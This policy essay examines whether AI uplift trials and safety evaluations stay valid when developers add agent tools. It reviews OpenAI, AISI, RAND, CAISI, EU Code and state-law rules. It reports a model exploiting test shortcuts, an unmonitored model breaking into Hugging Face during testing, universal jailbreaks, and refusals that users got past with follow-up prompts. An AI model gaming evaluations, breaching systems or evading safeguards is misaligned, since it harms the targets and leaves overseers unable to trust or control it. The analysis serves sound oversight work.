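OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice to outside testers. Many earlier tests treated a model as a chatbot that answers one question at a time. The playbook argues that results now depend heavily on the harness, which is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying after a mistake.

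Testers should choose a harness based on what they want to claim. To claim that a system can do something, they should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that one system is better than another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To claim that safeguards are adequate, they should test them against the strongest attack that the kind of attacker they have in mind could credibly mount.

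OpenAI asks people testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on that interface. Testing a model directly, without an agent, can miss abilities that customers have from the first day.

These choices can greatly affect results. In one cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score describes performance with one harness and one budget, not the most the model can do. Harnesses can also inflate results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed cases in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours.

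The playbook covers tests of AI systems, but its reasoning applies to trials with people. To support a claim about an agent, a trial must let participants hand work to the agent, with the same tools and limits that its customers have.

A new tool complicates the advice on comparisons, because the tool is part of the harness. If testers give both systems the same harness, they remove the difference they wanted to measure. A developer deciding whether an old trial still applies should therefore test each model with its own product's tools.

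OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when a system can make repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds at a computer-based task 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, it would need 50 attempts on average, so each success would cost about $250. Many attackers could afford that, so the 2% success rate is less reassuring than it looks. The expected cost matters most when an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. A low success rate is a greater obstacle in a laboratory, where each failure may use up a week and a batch of materials.

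### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

None of this helps readers unless developers describe what they tested. To address that problem, McCaslin and colleagues worked with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a reporting standard. Its full criteria cover chemistry and biology benchmarks, while an appendix gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Many of the criteria still apply to uplift studies, because both kinds of test need a clear account of the system, the comparison and the conclusion.

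For an uplift trial, a developer following the same criteria would report:

- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how testers tried to get the best performance
- which results would have ruled the dangerous ability in or out
- who was in the control group, how the researchers recruited them, and how they encouraged them to do their best
- the average result with its uncertainty, and any results under other conditions
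- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer had settled that in advance
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them

Small omissions can change what a reader may conclude. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, the upper bound on uplift depends on what the published plus-or-minus figures mean, which the system card could have explained in one more sentence. McCaslin and colleagues use the same trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information, but provides less when outsiders can't examine the method.

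For details that could help an attacker, the standard proposes that the developer give the full account to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. With this option, security doesn't justify leaving out the length of a trial or the tools participants had.

STREAM covers how well developers report a test, not whether the test was good or relevant. A developer could describe a chat-only trial perfectly and still use it to support a claim about an agent. The standard's summary checklist also has no item for the age of a result. A developer that reuses an old trial should therefore state when participants used the AI and list the differences between the tools they had and the tools customers have now.

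### The argument over light re-testing

Developers have good reasons not to study every update in depth. OpenAI points out that it can now improve and release models more often, and that testing has to keep pace. When it compresses or adjusts a model already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards, with little new stress-testing.

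Testing more often could make the tests worse. McCaslin and colleagues observe that staff and outside evaluators already work under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A team that has to run a full study for a new message limit has less time to test an agent released after it.

Critics object that the rules leave too much to OpenAI's discretion. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards mostly do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The triggers for re-testing are open to the same objection, because OpenAI decides whether a feature is "significant", whether a risk is "material", and whether the chance of reaching a threshold is "plausible".

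Such rules are also partly circular, because the company has to predict what a new configuration can do in order to decide whether to test it. If it underestimates the system, it may skip the test that would have corrected the mistake.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no monitoring on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The failure concerned monitoring and containment, not uplift, but it came from basing a safety measure on a forecast of the model's abilities.

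OpenAI responded with a simpler rule. The company says it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever Astra uses tools at all. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity being monitored, but nobody has to predict whether a particular run will be dangerous.

Developers could use a similar rule for re-testing. They would run automated tests on both the old and new configurations whenever they added a feature that lets a capable model browse, run code, operate other programs or keep working without the user. A longer message allowance or a new page layout would not require these tests. The Safety Advisory Group, or its equivalent elsewhere, would still decide whether the results justified a trial with people.

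Such a rule would be practical. OpenAI launched about ten major tool features, including ChatGPT agent, between March 2023 and September 2026, or roughly one every four months. OpenAI could also publish a short note with each launch, stating which earlier results it still relies on and why they remain valid with the new tool. At present, outsiders can read about the tests a developer ran, but they usually can't find out when a developer decided not to test.

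## What governments and their evaluators have done

Governments can check developers' decisions about re-testing by running their own studies or by setting rules. The UK has paid for trials with human participants, and the United States has signed testing agreements with developers. The European Union has written detailed rules on when developers must reassess a model.

### British studies with people

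The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes two results from AISI's biology studies with human participants.

In the first study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure involving a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. AISI scores AI-written plans out of ten, and a score below five means the plan lacks an essential component. It tried selected plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic.

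AISI published the odds ratio without the two groups' success rates, so readers can't tell how much higher the AI group's rate was, either in percentage points or as a multiple. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, the odds ratio would put the AI group at 34%, or 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If 50% of the internet group had done so, the AI group's rate would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

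Even the lower end of the interval is a substantial effect, so the result should hold as a minimum for later products that offer the same help. But AISI says it sometimes tests models with different safeguards from the public versions. It also doesn't name the models or describe the tools participants used. A developer therefore can't easily tell whether its product resembles the one in the study.

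AISI also reports that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for a control group, so this isn't evidence of uplift. Heavier use may have helped, but people who got further also had more to ask about.

### A cyber trial that agents overtook

AISI also commissioned RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. About half had AI tools, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

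The main test was whether participants could complete three simulated attacks from start to finish. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Safeguards slowed participants down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up messages.

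RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second study, which showed that AI agents could do the work that the trial's participants could not. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had used the models as chatbots and had up to eight hours.

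The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and stepped in only when a process froze. Someone with an agent like this no longer has to understand and carry out the model's advice, which is where many participants had failed. If 60% of novices could install and run the agent, and it then solved the challenge every time, novices would have a 60% success rate on attacks that almost nobody completed in the trial.

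That 60% is invented, because RAND didn't repeat the trial with new participants. The second study therefore shows what the agent can do but doesn't estimate uplift. It also can't separate the effect of the agent's tools from that of the newer models. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. The targets also had no active defenders.

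Despite these weaknesses, the second study means a developer can no longer use the first trial's null result to support a safety claim about a coding agent. The trial ended in January 2026, and the second study describes AI capabilities as of April. The null result was therefore out of date after about three months, before RAND had published it.

The cyber tasks took place entirely on computers, so no physical step held users back once an agent could do the work. In biology, laboratory work still involves physical steps, but the planning stages don't.

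### What AISI does between trials

AISI mostly relies on tests without human participants to keep up with new models. It published dozens of blog posts between January and late October 2026, most of them about automated tests, agents and safeguards. One covers a pilot study of worker productivity, but none reports a new misuse uplift trial with people. AISI may have run trials that it hasn't announced, since it withholds details of its most sensitive work. It said in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it hoped to publish more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory.

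The automated tests detect change quickly. In December 2025, AISI reported low success rates on the second and third of nine stages in one simulated cyberattack. By early May 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step simulations from start to finish.

AISI also spent two weeks improving the scaffold, or harness, of a single leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make seven to eight times as many attempts.

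This is better evidence about the effect of tools than most comparisons, because the underlying model stayed the same. But AISI also changed the instructions and the agent's design, so the gain can't be attributed to the tools alone. The test also can't measure how much of the gain would reach a person using the agent.

Safeguards can change just as fast. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other. AISI has found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested. The results of a six-month-old safeguard test could therefore be badly wrong about how much effort an attack takes today, even if they are still right that one is possible.

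### Testing agreements in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the US government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers measure what a model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

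NIST says the agreements allow testing before a model's public release and "post-deployment assessment". CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Permission to test released models lets CAISI retest a product when it gains a tool, without waiting for a new model, but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

NIST has also drafted AI 800-1, guidance on managing misuse risk. The guidance is voluntary, so it sets no legal deadline for a developer that adds an agent.

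The government can also restrict a model outright. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department order blocked foreign nationals from using them. Newsday reports that the ban was tied to cybersecurity concerns. When the department withdrew the controls, it cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps the people who use it, so the episode offers little guidance on when their results go out of date.

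### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) directly addresses added tools. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups behind its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive proof.

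Before a company puts a model on the market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules. The report has to justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include:

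- one of the conditions that the company listed has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through "access to additional tools"
- people use the model in a materially different way, or developers have built it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred
- new developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted"

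"Affordances" here means what a model's setup allows it to do, such as using tools or controlling equipment. The Code also counts the same underlying model with different tools as different versions, so a company can't avoid an update just because it didn't retrain the model.

The last ground applies directly to old trials. For example, RAND's second cyber study would have given a company that had relied on the first trial in its Model Report reason to revisit its argument, even if the company hadn't changed its product.

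The deadline depends on what prompted the update:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company plans a deliberate change that calls for an update | Full assessment and updated report before the change reaches customers |
| The company learns of another reason to update | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
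| The company has confirmed an updated report | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report promptly.

One exception to the six-month rule covers models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. Because affordances include tools, a company that has added an agent can't safely rely on this exception. OpenAI's version of the exception mentions only capabilities.

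The company still makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, as it does under its own rules, but the Code makes it defend that judgement to a regulator that can see the full Model Report. The public may see only a summary, and the Code requires companies to publish one only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### When a company may reuse older evidence

Under the Code, a company doing a full assessment need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". For example, it could keep its analysis of who might misuse the model and replace its tests of what the model can do.

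The Code asks companies to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". They must also put as much effort into getting good results from the model as the attackers they are worried about would. A trial that gave participants only a chat window fails the first requirement if the product can now browse the web and run code.

Companies can also use an earlier model as a reference point. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, some duties become lighter. The company doesn't need outside evaluators for its assessment, for instance, and may be able to skip the six-monthly updates. It has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

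- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference, including in tools and safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The third condition matters most for an added tool, because an agent could pass the benchmark condition if the tests were only multiple-choice questions.

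A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having been through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

The Code lists human uplift studies as a possible method, alongside benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, but doesn't require such a study. It suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most methods. That is enough time to run automated tests and question experts, but only about half the time participants spent in the 2025 laboratory trial. The AI Office could therefore receive a complete, on-time assessment with no new evidence about what people can do with the product.

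### The two state laws

Paskov and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. It is less clear whether either law covers a new tool added to an existing model.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Connecting an unchanged model to a browser alters the product considerably, but a developer could argue that it doesn't modify the model. The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

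SB 53 also requires large developers to follow those frameworks, which may matter more for tools than the reporting rule does. If OpenAI ignored the trigger for risky integrations in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it could be breaking California law as well as its own policy. A developer with a vaguer framework would have less to comply with.

New York modelled the final version of the RAISE Act on California's law, so a dispute about an added tool would probably also depend on whether the model had changed enough.

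### One agent launch under each set of rules

An invented case shows how much these approaches differ. A developer sells a chat product based on one of its most capable models. Six months ago it finished a biology trial in which novices using the product did not do statistically significantly better than people with only the internet. It now wants to add an agent mode that can browse, run code and work unattended, without changing the model or its safeguards. The developer has signed the EU Code and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

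| Rules | What the developer would have to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Nothing; AISI can test the agent if the developer cooperates | No deadline |
| US federal | Nothing automatic; CAISI can assess the agent before or after launch | No deadline |
| EU Code | Carry out a full risk assessment and update the Model Report, if the change is material | Before launch |
| California | Follow its own framework; publish a report if the agent counts as a substantial modification | By launch, for the report |
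| New York | Probably much the same as in California | Probably by launch |

Under the EU Code, the developer would have trouble arguing that the change is immaterial, because an agent that can browse and run code has new tools and customers will use it differently from a chat window. If the developer gives evaluators the suggested 20 business days, the evaluators need to start at least four weeks before launch, with more time to write and approve the report.

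The developer could keep the old trial in its report as evidence about the chat mode, which customers can still use. To assess the agent, the developer could begin as RAND did, by running it with its real tools on the tasks from the old trial. If the agent completed planning steps that many participants had failed, the null result would no longer support the claim. If it failed the same steps, that would give the developer some reassurance, but the developer would still need to consider how a person might help the agent past them.

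The developer might decide that the agent isn't a material change and launch it without an assessment. The six-month rule would still require the developer to update its Model Report. If it last updated the report when the trial ended, the next update is due now. If it updated the report two months ago, customers could use the agent for four months before the next update was due.

None of these rules would require the developer to repeat the trial with human participants. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report on the uplift their models may provide. Such a rule would be most useful if developers also had to state which tools the participants had. Otherwise, the EU's AI Office would have to work out whether an uplift figure came from a chatbot or an agent.
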